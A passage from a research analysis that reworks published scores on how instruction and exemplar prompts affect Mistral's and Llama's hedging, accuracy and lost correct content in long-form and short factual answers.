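| | Hedged exemplars | 85.6 | 32.4 | 5.58 | 88.3 | 40.6 | 4.01 |
| | Paired exemplars | 86.1 | 35.1 | 5.08 | 86.7 | 42.2 | 4.78 |
| WildHallu | No request | 71.5 | – | 8.31 | 74.4 | – | 6.24 |
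| | Instruction | 75.4 | 48.6 | 5.20 | 78.7 | 45.8 | 3.29 |
| | Hedged exemplars | 72.6 | 57.3 | 10.1 | 80.2 | 48.6 | 3.44 |
| | Paired exemplars | 73.4 | 51.6 | 9.80 | 84.0 | 48.1 | 2.33 |

For Mistral, the instruction alone gave the highest FA and the fewest errors on all three sets of questions. Adding exemplars made the results worse. On biographies, the answers still had fewer errors than with no request to express uncertainty. But hedged exemplars raised the number of errors from 4.55 to 5.58 on LongFact and from 8.31 to 10.1 on WildHallu. Paired exemplars had nearly the same effect.

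Llama responded better to exemplars, except on LongFact. Paired exemplars cut its errors from 20.4 to 9.86 on biographies and from 6.24 to 2.33 on WildHallu. On LongFact, the instruction cut errors from 7.45 to 2.67, more than either kind of exemplar did. Hedged exemplars did not produce the fewest errors or the highest FA in any of the six combinations of model and question set.

The prompt with the highest FA also had the highest UA only for Mistral's biographies. On LongFact, UA was 30% to 42%, but the models got only about one claim in seven wrong without an uncertainty prompt, so their hedges fell on facts they did not know two to three times as often as random hedges would have. For Llama's biographies with paired exemplars, UA was 46.3%, about the same as the 48% of claims that Llama got wrong without an uncertainty prompt. This comparison is rough, because the error rate covers the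 claims the model chose to make, while UA depends on its answers to separate short questions. Still, paired exemplars removed the most errors from Llama's biographies, yet the hedges they produced seem to have been hardly better than random. Many of the errors probably disappeared because Llama wrote less.

### Recovering the correct claims

Yang and colleagues don't publish the number of correct claims for any of the three prompts, but a reader can calculate it as incorrect claims × FA / (1 − FA). This formula is exact only if FA comes from all claims pooled together. If the researchers instead calculated FA for each answer and then averaged, the result could be off. The formula reproduces the correct-claim counts they do publish for Mistral with no request, which are 17.7 for biographies, 28.4 for LongFact and 20.8 for WildHallu. It also comes within 0.2 of a claim of the six counts published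 for Mistral after further training. They publish no counts for Llama, so calculating its figures requires assuming that they scored both models in the same way.

The next table applies the formula to every prompt. The counts of correct claims per answer are calculated from the published scores, and only those in Mistral's first row appear in the paper.

| Prompt | Mistral, biographies | Mistral, LongFact | Mistral, WildHallu | Llama, biographies | Llama, LongFact | Llama, WildHallu |
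|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 17.7 | 28.4 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 43.9 | 18.1 |
| Instruction | 17.2 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 22.3 | 12.2 |
| Hedged exemplars | 16.3 | 33.2 | 26.8 | 16.6 | 30.3 | 13.9 |
| Paired exemplars | 17.5 | 31.5 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 31.2 | 12.2 |

On LongFact, the instruction removed about 60% of the errors from both models' answers, but it also removed about half of the correct claims. Their number fell from 28.4 to 14.2 for Mistral and from 43.9 to 22.3 for Llama. This loss is almost invisible in FA, which rose by only two to four points.

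The same thing happened on ASQA, a fourth set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. The researchers tested the instruction there but not the exemplars. Errors fell from 4.00 to 1.73 per answer for Mistral and from 3.88 to 1.73 for Llama. Correct claims, calculated with the same formula, fell from 9.9 to 4.8 for Mistral and from 13.7 to 6.6 for Llama.

A correct claim can be lost because the model hedged it or left it out. LoGU has no counts of hedged claims for the prompts, but omission more likely explains most of the loss. On LongFact, the number of claims stated without a hedge fell from 33 to 16 for Mistral and from 51 to 25 for Llama. Hedging alone could explain these drops only if the models had hedged about half of their claims. In UNCLE, whose questions leave less room for omission, the same two models hedged only 1% to 2% of facts under a very similar instruction.

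The opening of the LongFact prompt may also have shortened the answers. The prompt begins with an instruction to answer "the given question about a specific object" before it mentions uncertainty, which could lead to a more direct reply than the question alone. A prompt with that opening and no request for uncertainty would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

The exemplars had the reverse effect on Mistral, making its answers longer. On WildHallu, its answers grew from 29 unhedged claims to 37 with either kind of exemplar. They gained about six correct claims and between one and two incorrect ones, so FA rose slightly despite the higher error count. On LongFact, Mistral also wrote more, and FA fell by less than one point. It is unclear why examples of caution would make a model write more. The one sample answer that the paper prints is short. Copying its length could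 explain Llama's shorter answers on the same questions, but not Mistral's longer ones.

### The price of removing an error

The exchange is easier to compare across prompts as a price, the number of correct claims an answer loses for each error it loses:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{correct claims before} - \text{correct claims after}}{\text{errors before} - \text{errors after}}$$

With the instruction on LongFact, Mistral's answers lost 14.2 correct claims and 2.7 errors, or 5.3 correct claims per error removed. With paired exemplars on biographies, Llama's answers lost 6.8 correct claims and 10.5 errors, or 0.65 correct claims per error removed. These are net changes, because a new answer can also contain correct claims that the first one lacked. The last row shows the same ratio for deleting claims at random from the answers the models wrote with no request.

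| Prompt | Mistral, biographies | Mistral, LongFact | Mistral, WildHallu | Llama, biographies | Llama, LongFact | Llama, WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.08 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Hedged exemplars | 0.27 | errors rose | errors rose | 0.62 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Paired exemplars | 0.10 | errors rose | errors rose | 0.65 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Random deletion | 0.63 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

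The price depends heavily on how many errors the original answer contained. Suppose that a prompt removes a share *p* of the correct claims and a share *q* of the errors. Then

$$\text{price} = \frac{p}{q} \times \frac{\text{correct claims before}}{\text{errors before}}$$

The first factor describes how well the prompt singles out errors, and the second depends only on the original answer. When most of an answer is correct, even a fairly selective prompt removes mostly correct claims. Llama's LongFact answers contained 5.9 correct claims for every error, and its biographies only 1.1, so a prompt that singled out errors equally well in both would remove more than five times as many correct claims per error removed on LongFact.

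The first factor shows how selective each prompt was. On LongFact, the instruction was not very selective, since it removed 50% of Mistral's correct claims and 59% of its errors, and 49% and 64% of Llama's. Paired exemplars did better on Llama's WildHallu answers, removing 33% of the correct claims and 63% of the errors. The most selective result in the table is the instruction on Mistral's biographies, which removed 20% of the errors and under 3% of the correct claims. But the loss of correct claims there is less than half a claim per answer, so a small change in the measured averages could double it or reduce it to zero.

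When an answer loses both correct and incorrect claims, its FA rises if and only if it loses fewer correct claims per incorrect claim removed than in the row for random deletion. A higher FA therefore shows only that the model did better than random cuts, which is a low standard. A model might meet it without identifying which claims are doubtful. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer answers have lower factual precision, so a model may gain some accuracy just by stopping earlier.

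Whether a prompt is worth using depends on how much harm an error does. In the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, a correct claim earns one point and an error loses *L* points. A prompt scores the same as no request when *L* equals the number of correct claims lost per error removed. On LongFact, the instruction is worthwhile only if an error does at least about five times as much harm as a correct claim does good. For Llama's biographies, any of the three prompts is worthwhile if errors and correct claims matter equally.

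The rule can also reverse the ranking of the prompts. With *L* at 1, Mistral's WildHallu answers score 12.5 points with no request, 10.7 with the instruction, 16.7 with hedged exemplars and 17.2 with paired ones. The instruction comes last despite having the fewest errors and the highest FA, because the exemplars' longer answers contain many more correct claims. It ranks first only when *L* is above about 2.4. These scores include no credit for hedges, although a reader may get some use from a warning that a fact is uncertain.

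In some cases the value of *L* doesn't matter. On WildHallu, Llama stated about 12.2 correct claims with either the instruction or paired exemplars, but it made 3.29 errors with the instruction and 2.33 with the exemplars. On Mistral's biographies, the instruction produced more correct claims and fewer errors than hedged exemplars.

### What a lost claim is worth

If lost content is measured by counting claims, losing a person's profession counts the same as losing the exact date of their third marriage. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) instead measures coverage, the share of the original answer's information that a revised answer keeps. It defines risk as the share of claims in an answer that lack support. A claim carries more information if it narrows down whom or what it could describe. An exact date of birth carries more information than "born in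 London" because it fits far fewer people.

If every claim counts equally, the instruction lowered Mistral's risk on LongFact only slightly, from 13.8% to 11.5%, but cut its coverage sharply, to 49%. If claims are weighted by how much information they contain, the loss could be larger or smaller, depending on whether Mistral dropped specific details or general remarks.

Goren and colleagues also show that making doubtful claims vaguer can remove errors while losing less correct content than deleting those claims. In their method, the model splits its answer into claims, rates its confidence in each, and replaces the doubtful ones with vaguer versions it is more confident about. If it is unsure of an exact date of birth, for example, it can still give the year. Across five models and two sets of questions, this improved the overall balance of risk and coverage by up to 35.61% compared with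 removing the doubtful claims. The method takes several steps, so it isn't a direct alternative to a single prompt, but the result suggests that some of the correct content LoGU's prompts removed could have been kept.

Another approach is to check whether the answer still contains the important facts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) lists relevant facts from documents retrieved for each question and measures how many the answer covers. LoGU couldn't report a score like this because its question sets have no reference answers. Its results therefore don't show whether the 22 facts lost from Llama's LongFact answers were central or marginal.

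Some of the lost claims may have been irrelevant to the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that FActScore, the procedure LoGU follows, counts any claim the evidence supports as correct, even if it is irrelevant. When they filtered out irrelevant claims in their tests, precision (their counterpart to FA) fell by 4 to 15 points for the methods that wrote long answers. If Mistral's and Llama's LongFact answers were padded with true but irrelevant claims, the losses above overstate how much useful content disappeared. The extra correct claims in Mistral's WildHallu answers with exemplars would then be less valuable too.

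### The same prompts on a fixed list of facts

UNCLE avoids part of this problem because its questions name the facts to cover and its scoring penalizes omissions. Yang and colleagues tested the same three prompts on UNCLE with the same two models, but they did not include a run without a request for uncertainty.

The published scores show how many of every 100 requested facts a model hedged, and how many of the rest were correct or incorrect. The share of facts hedged is UUR times the share of facts the model did not know, divided by UA. FA then splits the remaining facts into correct and incorrect. The first three columns of figures are calculated this way, and the last two are percentages from the paper.

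| Model | Prompt | Correct | Incorrect or omitted | Hedged | FA | KCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Instruction | 57.4 | 41.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 81.6 |
| | Hedged exemplars | 53.7 | 38.8 | 7.5 | 58.1 | 75.8 |
| | Paired exemplars | 53.6 | 37.8 | 8.6 | 58.6 | 75.8 |
| Mistral | Instruction | 51.7 | 46.4 | 1.9 | 52.7 | 78.9 |
| | Hedged exemplars | 51.7 | 42.5 | 5.8 | 54.9 | 79.8 |
| | Paired exemplars | 52.9 | 44.7 | 2.5 | 54.2 | 79.7 |

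The results for Mistral contradict LoGU's. Hedged exemplars left about four fewer errors per 100 facts than the instruction did, with no loss of correct facts, and KCR rose slightly. In LoGU, they produced more errors than the instruction on every set of questions. Length may explain part of this difference, because exemplars made Mistral write more on LongFact and WildHallu, and each extra claim could also be wrong. A fixed list of facts removes that effect. Length can't be the whole explanation, because in LoGU the exemplars also had lower FA than the instruction, and FA doesn't depend directly on the number of claims.

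For Llama, paired exemplars had almost no advantage over the instruction in UNCLE. FA was 58.0% with the instruction and 58.6% with the exemplars, compared with 53.8% and 60.6% in LoGU's biographies. The exemplars did make Llama hedge more in UNCLE, but they removed about one correct fact for each error. This would be expected if much of Llama's improvement in LoGU came from shorter answers, since UNCLE's scoring gives no credit for brevity. UNCLE also covers topics other than people, so the difference in subject matter could contribute.

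### How far the results carry

LoGU compares the prompts on two small models, using one set of ten exemplars per prompt. Different exemplars might have changed the ranking, but the paper didn't test any. It also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness, and reports neither repeated runs nor error bars for these scores. Mistral's FA on LongFact was 86.2% with no request, 86.1% with paired exemplars and 85.6% with hedged ones. These differences are too small to rank the prompts. The number of correct claims varied much more. Mistral's answers averaged about 14 with the instruction and 33 with hedged exemplars, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between averages over many questions.

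Amatya and colleagues give a reason for more caution about small gains in FA. They reproduced five training methods that earlier papers had said make models more factual, and compared them on Llama-3.1-8B with the same scoring procedure. Hardly any of the methods was significantly better than the untrained model on any set of questions. Changing the judge, the source of evidence or the expected number of facts changed the scores more than any of the methods did. They tested training rather than prompts, but scored long answers in much the same way as LoGU.

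Their reproductions show the same tradeoff between accuracy and content. In a short run of one method, FactGRPO, precision on general factual questions rose from 61.9% to 64.7%, while supported claims per answer fell from 20.0 to 18.1. The original paper reported gains in both.

No one appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on newer models. The closest early result for a stronger model is in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), where asking GPT-4 to express uncertainty when writing biographies improved both its accuracy and its calibration. This supports using a plain instruction with a capable model, but does not show how exemplars would have compared.

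*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models with an abstention baseline, in which a model can refuse to write a long answer at all. The paper's main score combines the share of claims that evidence supports with the number of supported claims, relative to the number a good answer should contain. Averaged over five sets of questions, abstention lowered this score from 65.6 to 30.2 for Qwen3-8B, from 67.5 to 44.2 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 24.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. By this measure, the loss of correct content far outweighed the errors avoided, though LoGU's prompts ask for doubt about individual claims and not for refusals.

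## What do the same prompts do to short factual questions?

A short factual question gives a model only one fact to state or hedge, so a needless hedge deprives the reader of the whole answer rather than just one detail of a biography. UNCLE can measure this loss in both formats because its prompts cover the same facts in a paragraph and one at a time.

Yang and colleagues test what a model knows in the same way for both formats. If a model hedges a film's running time in one format but states it without hedging in the other, the difference can't be due to one format having harder facts. The published scores support this, since they imply nearly the same share of unknown facts for each model, regardless of which format or prompt is used to calculate it.

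### Scores on short questions

The table gives the scores for short questions in percent.

| Model | Prompt | FA | UA | UUR | KCR | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Instruction | 63.3 | 42.3 | 2.4 | 89.2 | 55.8 |
| | Hedged exemplars | 72.4 | 41.3 | 86.2 | 23.4 | 47.6 |
| | Paired exemplars | 69.1 | 39.8 | 92.1 | 13.9 | 44.0 |
| Mistral | Instruction | 58.8 | 25.9 | 3.5 | 89.7 | 53.8 |
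| | Hedged exemplars | 71.6 | 53.5 | 58.1 | 67.5 | 63.6 |
| | Paired exemplars | 60.0 | 45.4 | 16.0 | 83.6 | 55.6 |

With the instruction alone, Llama hedged on almost none of its unknown facts. Hedged exemplars raised that share to 86.2% and paired exemplars to 92.1%, but Llama then stated far fewer of its known facts. It gave 89.2% of them correctly with the instruction alone, 23.4% with hedged exemplars and 13.9% with paired ones. FA rose by six to nine points despite this loss, because it covers only the few answers that Llama still gave without a hedge.

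Mistral responded quite differently to the same prompts. With hedged exemplars, it hedged more than half of the facts it did not know but still stated two-thirds of those it knew, and its EA rose by almost ten points. Paired exemplars, which had the strongest effect on Llama, had a much weaker effect on Mistral.

Yang and colleagues write that prompts and training both improve on the plain instruction, and they point to large gains in UA and UUR. For Llama's short answers, only UUR improved. UA fell slightly with either kind of example, and EA fell by 8 to 12 points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the prompts with examples produce too much uncertainty, citing Llama's 92.1% and 13.9% as an example.

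### Llama's answers to 1,000 questions

To make the tradeoff easier to see, we calculated the counts below from the published scores. They don't appear in the paper. Llama knew about 615 of 1,000 facts and did not know the other 385, according to the formula we applied earlier to the ten models. We then used KCR and UUR to calculate how many known facts it stated correctly and how many unknown facts it hedged, and UA and FA to calculate the remaining counts.

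| | Instruction | Hedged exemplars | Paired exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known facts (615)** | | | |
| Stated correctly | 549 | 144 | 85 |
| Stated incorrectly | 53 | 2 | 8 |
| Hedged | 13 | 469 | 522 |
| **Unknown facts (385)** | | | |
| Stated correctly | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated incorrectly | 306 | 53 | 30 |
| Hedged | 9 | 332 | 355 |

Compared with the instruction, paired exemplars produced appropriate hedges on 346 more unknown facts but correct statements of 464 fewer known facts. EA counts these changes equally, so the net loss of 118 facts in 1,000 lowered it by 11.8 points.

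The scores for paired exemplars are slightly inconsistent. If Llama stated 85 of its 615 known facts correctly, it hedged at most 530, so UA must be at least 40.1%, but the paper reports 39.8%. The table uses the paper's KCR, UUR and FA, which give a UA of 40.5%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

With the instruction, Llama correctly answered 70 "unknown" facts that it had just missed five times each. This may be partly because the five attempts used extra randomness, while the final answer was the model's most likely one, according to the paper's description of the scoring. GPT-4o also accepted some partly correct answers. So an "unknown" fact is one that Llama usually gets wrong, not necessarily one it never learned.

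Llama recalls some of the known facts unreliably and had good reason to hedge on them, but they can't explain most of the over-hedging. With the instruction and no examples, Llama failed to state only 66 of its 615 known facts correctly. With paired exemplars, it hedged on 522 of them, so at least 456 of those hedges were on facts it had stated correctly with the instruction.

### Comparison with random hedging

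If Llama hedged at random, its UA would be 38.5%, the share of facts it did not know. With paired exemplars, its UA was 39.8%. The 1.3-point difference may well be real, since UNCLE has more than 20,000 short questions, but it is so small that a hedge gives the reader almost no information about whether Llama knows the answer.

When a model hedges this often, UA can't rise far above the random level, however well the hedges are placed. Llama hedged about 877 of 1,000 facts, so even if those had included all 385 unknown ones, UA would have been only 44%. A fairer check is to compare the number of unknown facts covered with the number expected from random hedges. Llama's hedges covered 355, compared with about 338 for random ones. With hedged exemplars, the figures are 332 and 308. In both cases, hundreds of hedges covered only about 20 more unknown facts than random hedges would have.

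Llama's unhedged answers were right 69.1% of the time with paired exemplars, compared with 63.3% with the instruction. This gain is modest, and with paired exemplars Llama gave an unhedged answer to about one question in eight, which leaves the reader without a usable answer to the rest.

For Mistral, random hedging would give a UA of about 41.5%. With hedged exemplars, its UA was 53.5%, so its hedges were clearly better than random. Out of 1,000 facts, Mistral hedged about 241 of the 415 it did not know, while the same total number of hedges placed at random would have covered 179. The number of known facts it stated correctly fell by 130, from 525 to 395, but EA rose because it hedged 227 more unknown facts.

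Mistral's scores for this prompt have a larger discrepancy than Llama's. Given its KCR, Mistral hedged at most 190 of its 585 known facts, so its UA must be at least 55.9%, more than two points above the published figure. Averaging scores over UNCLE's five topics could explain the gap. By either figure, the hedges did 12 to 14 points better than random.

The other two prompts helped Mistral less. With paired exemplars, it hedged only about 146 facts in 1,000, and UA was 45.4%, four points above random. With the instruction, it hedged about 56 in 1,000, mostly facts it could recall at least some of the time, and UA was 25.9%, far below random.

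### How costly must an error be?

Under the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, a prompt that replaces both errors and correct answers with hedges improves the score only if *L*, the penalty for an error, is high enough. If *L* is very high, hedging every answer, which always scores zero, does better still. Hedging everything is therefore a useful comparison, since it requires no knowledge.

The next table gives the results for 1,000 short questions, again calculated from the published scores.

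| Model | Prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Hedged | Beats the instruction if *L* is above | Beats hedging everything if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Instruction | 619 | 359 | 22 | – | 1.72 |
| | Hedged exemplars | 144 | 55 | 801 | 1.56 | 2.62 |
| | Paired exemplars | 85 | 38 | 877 | 1.66 | 2.24 |
| Mistral | Instruction | 555 | 389 | 56 | – | 1.43 |
| | Hedged exemplars | 407 | 162 | 431 | 0.65 | 2.51 |
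| | Paired exemplars | 512 | 342 | 146 | 0.91 | 1.50 |

For Llama, hedged exemplars are the best option only when an error does 1.56 to 2.62 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Even then, they gain little. With *L* at 2, they score 34 points over 1,000 questions, compared with −99 for the instruction and 0 for hedging everything. Paired exemplars are never the best option, because they beat hedged exemplars only when *L* is above about 3.5, where hedging everything beats both.

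With exemplars in the prompt, Llama lost 1.56 or 1.66 correct answers for each error removed. Replacing a random selection of its answers to the plain instruction with hedges would lose 1.72 correct answers per error, so the exemplars were only slightly more selective than chance.

Mistral's hedged exemplars are the best option over a much wider range. They beat the instruction once an error does about 0.65 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and they beat hedging everything until it does 2.5 times as much. With *L* at 1, they score 245 points and the instruction scores 166. If the published UA is right and the other scores are slightly off, the lower limit rises only to about 0.70.

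These thresholds give no credit for hedges, but a credit for every hedge would help the option of hedging everything most of all.

### The same facts in paragraphs

When the same models covered the same facts in paragraphs, the exemplars had far weaker effects.

| Model | Prompt | UA | UUR | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Instruction | 41.2 | 1.1 | 50.7 |
| | Hedged exemplars | 64.0 | 12.5 | 51.5 |
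| | Paired exemplars | 51.1 | 11.4 | 51.0 |
| Mistral | Instruction | 46.7 | 2.2 | 46.9 |
| | Hedged exemplars | 50.6 | 7.0 | 49.5 |
| | Paired exemplars | 46.8 | 2.8 | 47.7 |

EA moved by less than three points in every case. Neither model hedged more than an eighth of the facts it did not know, so most gaps in knowledge still led to an error or an omission. With hedged exemplars, Llama hedged about 75 facts in 1,000, which is less than one hedge in every two paragraphs if each paragraph has to cover six facts, as the one on *V for Vendetta* does.

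Llama hedged little in paragraphs, but its hedges were much better placed than in short answers. With hedged exemplars, 48 of its 75 hedges fell on unknown facts, compared with 29 expected by chance. That gain of 19 is nearly as large as the gain of 24 in short answers, where Llama used more than ten times as many hedges. Llama also stated only about 36 fewer known facts correctly than with the instruction, compared with 405 fewer in short answers. Mistral's hedges, by contrast, were slightly better placed in short answers than in paragraphs.

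The totals also give a minimum for how often Llama treated the same fact differently in the two formats. Out of 1,000 facts, it hedged about 801 when asked about each one separately and 75 when writing a paragraph. Even if all 75 were among the 801, that leaves about 726 facts that it hedged when asked separately but stated without hedging or left out in the paragraph. With paired exemplars, the minimum is 791.

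Yang and colleagues compare the formats fact by fact for the instruction and for trained models, but not for the prompts with exemplars. With the instruction, Llama left 91.8% of facts unhedged in both formats and hedged 0.1% in both. It hedged hardly any of the same facts in one format as in the other.

### Why the format matters

One likely reason is that a model copies the proportion of doubt in its examples. All ten hedged exemplars are meant to express uncertainty, and for a short question the hedge may be the whole answer. The prompt then contains ten questions in a row answered only with a statement of ignorance. In a biography, the same hedge appears among several plain statements. A model that copied these proportions would hedge nearly every short answer but only a few facts in each paragraph of biography, as Llama did. Mistral's hedging rose less in short answers, so it either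 copied the proportions less closely or gave more weight to the question itself.

UNCLE doesn't vary this proportion, but *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does. It uses several prompts that encourage models to refuse questions when they are uncertain. The prompts differ in how strongly the instruction encourages refusal and in how many of the example answers read "UNANSWERED". A similar test on UNCLE could keep the instruction fixed, mix confident answers to easy questions with the hedged ones, and measure whether Llama's KCR recovers.

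Copying can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also over-hedged short answers without any examples. Yang and colleagues tried a fourth prompt, in which the model writes a draft and then rewrites its uncertain claims to express uncertainty. In short answers, Llama's UUR was 84.5% and its KCR was 21.5%, close to the results with hedged exemplars. In paragraphs, they were 12.4% and 73.2%. Mistral's UUR was similar in both formats, at 7.4% in short answers and 8.6% in paragraphs.

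Llama may therefore respond to any strong request for doubt by adding a hedge somewhere in its answer. A paragraph contains several facts, so Llama can meet the request by hedging just one, perhaps the most doubtful. In a short answer, the hedge has to go on the only fact, however certain it is. This would explain why Llama hedged so much more in short answers and why its hedges were better placed in paragraphs. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why Mistral behaved differently.

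In a paragraph, the model can also be cautious by leaving a fact out, which doesn't raise UUR. With hedged exemplars, Llama lost 36 known facts in paragraphs, and extra hedges account for only about 21 of them. The other 15 became errors or omissions, which the paper doesn't separate. In a short answer, the model can hardly omit the fact without refusing to answer, and a refusal counts as a hedge.

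Models also recall facts less accurately in long answers, whether or not the prompt asks them to express uncertainty. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters for 3,000 facts, one at a time and then in groups of five. Almost all the models were more accurate when asked for one fact at a time. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, although part of that drop could be because the later facts were harder.

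The same study found that correct and incorrect answers come in runs. The next fact was correct 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row, but only 24% of the time after three errors in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, in which one answer influences the next. If confident wording has a similar momentum, a paragraph that opens with plain statements would tend to continue that way, with few hedges. But the study measured correctness, not hedging. The runs could also arise without momentum. Half of the topics come from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, and a model will tend to get all five facts right about a famous subject and all five wrong about an obscure one.

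The printed template for short paired exemplars includes a "Bad Answer", but the one for paragraphs does not. If the researchers used the templates as printed, they showed Llama confident answers marked as bad only in the short-question prompts. That could have added to its over-hedging with paired exemplars, but hedged exemplars, which contain no bad answers, had nearly the same effect.

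## When do in-context examples help, and when do they hurt?

Ten hedged examples made Llama hedge most of its short answers, even on facts it knew, but few of the facts in its paragraphs. To predict when examples will help, we need to separate what a model copies from them easily from what it has trouble learning. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) expresses in-context learning as a formula:

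$$\hat{y} \sim p_{\text{LM}}(\hat{y} \mid d_1, d_2, \dots, d_K, x)$$

The probability of each answer the model might give depends on the new question and on the examples in the prompt, each of which has a question and an answer. Examples with hedged answers make the model more likely to hedge. This is useful only if the increase is larger for questions the model can't answer than for those it can. If the increase is the same for every question, the model hedges more often, but its hedging is no better a guide to which questions it can't answer.

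### What a model copies

A hedged example shows how to phrase a hedge and how long an answer should be, and a set of examples also shows how often to hedge. A model can copy all of this from the text. Learning when to hedge is much harder. The model would have to detect that it hasn't learned the hedged facts and has learned the others, then make the same check on a new question. Ten short answers that all express doubt can't convey this rule, because they fit "always hedge" just as well as "hedge when unsure".

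Early research suggests that models rely heavily on the surface features of in-context examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks, and found that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely reduced performance. The examples helped mainly by showing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer. If hedging works the same way, a model mostly learns from a hedged example that "I am not sure" is an acceptable answer, whether or not the doubt in the example was justified.

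The comparison has limits. A model that can already tell a positive review from a negative one needs examples only to show the format, so wrong labels do little harm. It may not be as good at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. The models also date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may rely more on the link between question and label.

The order of the examples can matter too. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that changing the examples, their order or the prompt format could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. One cause was GPT-3's bias toward answers near the end of the prompt. If all ten short answers are hedged, reordering them can't remove this bias, because the last one is always a hedge.

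Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by following the examples with an input with no content, such as "N/A". They then adjusted the model's probabilities so that every answer was equally likely for that input, which raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Researchers could run a similar check on hedged examples by adding a question the model can certainly answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" If the model replied "I don't know", it would be copying the examples rather than assessing whether it could answer.

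Words of doubt in a prompt can also change which answer the model gives. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 phrases to trivia questions and let GPT-3 complete the answer. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 averaged 47% accuracy after phrases expressing doubt and 40% after phrases expressing certainty. On one set, accuracy was 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's".

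The difference may come from the text that models learn from. In the Stack Exchange portion of a popular training dataset, phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I know" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. Phrases such as "it could be" were more common in answers (436 per million) than in questions (222). GPT-3 may therefore have linked doubtful wording with people answering questions. These prompts contained no examples, but the result suggests that hedged examples could affect the facts in an answer as well as its tone.

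### Doubt or omission?

The effect of hedged examples also depends on what they contain. LoGU, by Yang and colleagues, prints a paired exemplar about Vycta.co.ke that contrasts a vague 25-word answer with a detailed 100-word one, and neither expresses doubt. The one supposedly hedged exemplar it prints, out of ten, repeats the short answer word for word, so it contains no hedge either.

LoGU's prompt for revising a draft has the same problem. Its instruction is to reword doubtful information so that it reflects uncertainty, and its example is a biography of the Mexican drug trafficker Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo before and after revision. The revised version leaves out his date of birth, his place of birth and the statement that his criminal career began in the 1960s, without indicating that any of these is uncertain.

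All three printed examples therefore demonstrate omission. The answers that the same researchers used to train models hedge explicitly. One of them, a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand, contains the phrase "I am not sure where" about a job she may have had. If most of the ten exemplars resemble the printed one, LoGU compared training on explicit hedges with prompts that demonstrated shorter, vaguer answers. Its results would then be weak evidence of how well a model can learn from hedged examples in a prompt.

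If the exemplars taught the models to omit information, that would explain why Llama's answers were shorter with exemplars, but not why Mistral's were longer on LongFact and WildHallu. Both models also expressed some doubt with exemplars in the prompt, though the instruction above the exemplars could have caused this.

UNCLE's short exemplars almost certainly contained explicit doubt. With them, the share of short answers that Llama hedged rose from about 2% to 80%, which would be hard to explain if the exemplars were all plain, brief answers. So the over-hedging that Yang and colleagues found on short questions is better evidence about hedged examples than LoGU's scores are.

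### Examples that match the model's own gaps

A handwritten example that hedges a fact the model knows demonstrates the wrong behavior. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing examples according to GPT-3's own confidence.

The examples came from 48 questions, selected so that the probability GPT-3 gave to the correct answer was spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One version of the prompt added a phrase of doubt, such as "I think", to each answer with a probability below 50% and left the others plain. Another added a phrase of certainty, such as "I'm sure", to each answer with a probability above 50%. About half of the examples in each version therefore carried a phrase, and it always reflected GPT-3's own confidence.

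GPT-3 then answered 100 trivia questions. With the examples of doubt, it was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't. The hedges were somewhat informative, but a reader who ignored every hedged answer would have discarded about three correct answers for each wrong one. With the examples of certainty, GPT-3 was right 80% of the time when it added a phrase of certainty and 79% when it didn't, so the phrase didn't help identify correct answers.

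Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 followed the 50% rule, using an F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-3 learned the rule only weakly, even with 48 examples that matched its own confidence. Its score was the average of the F1 for answers that should carry a phrase and the F1 for answers that shouldn't. The best phrase of doubt scored 0.56 and the best phrase of certainty 0.53, compared with 0.45 for random guessing. Averaged over all the phrases tried, the scores were 0.52 for doubt and 0.49 for certainty.

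GPT-3's hedges were somewhat related to its internal uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and is zero when all of it is on one answer. GPT-3's entropy averaged 0.70 when it hedged and 0.52 when it didn't.

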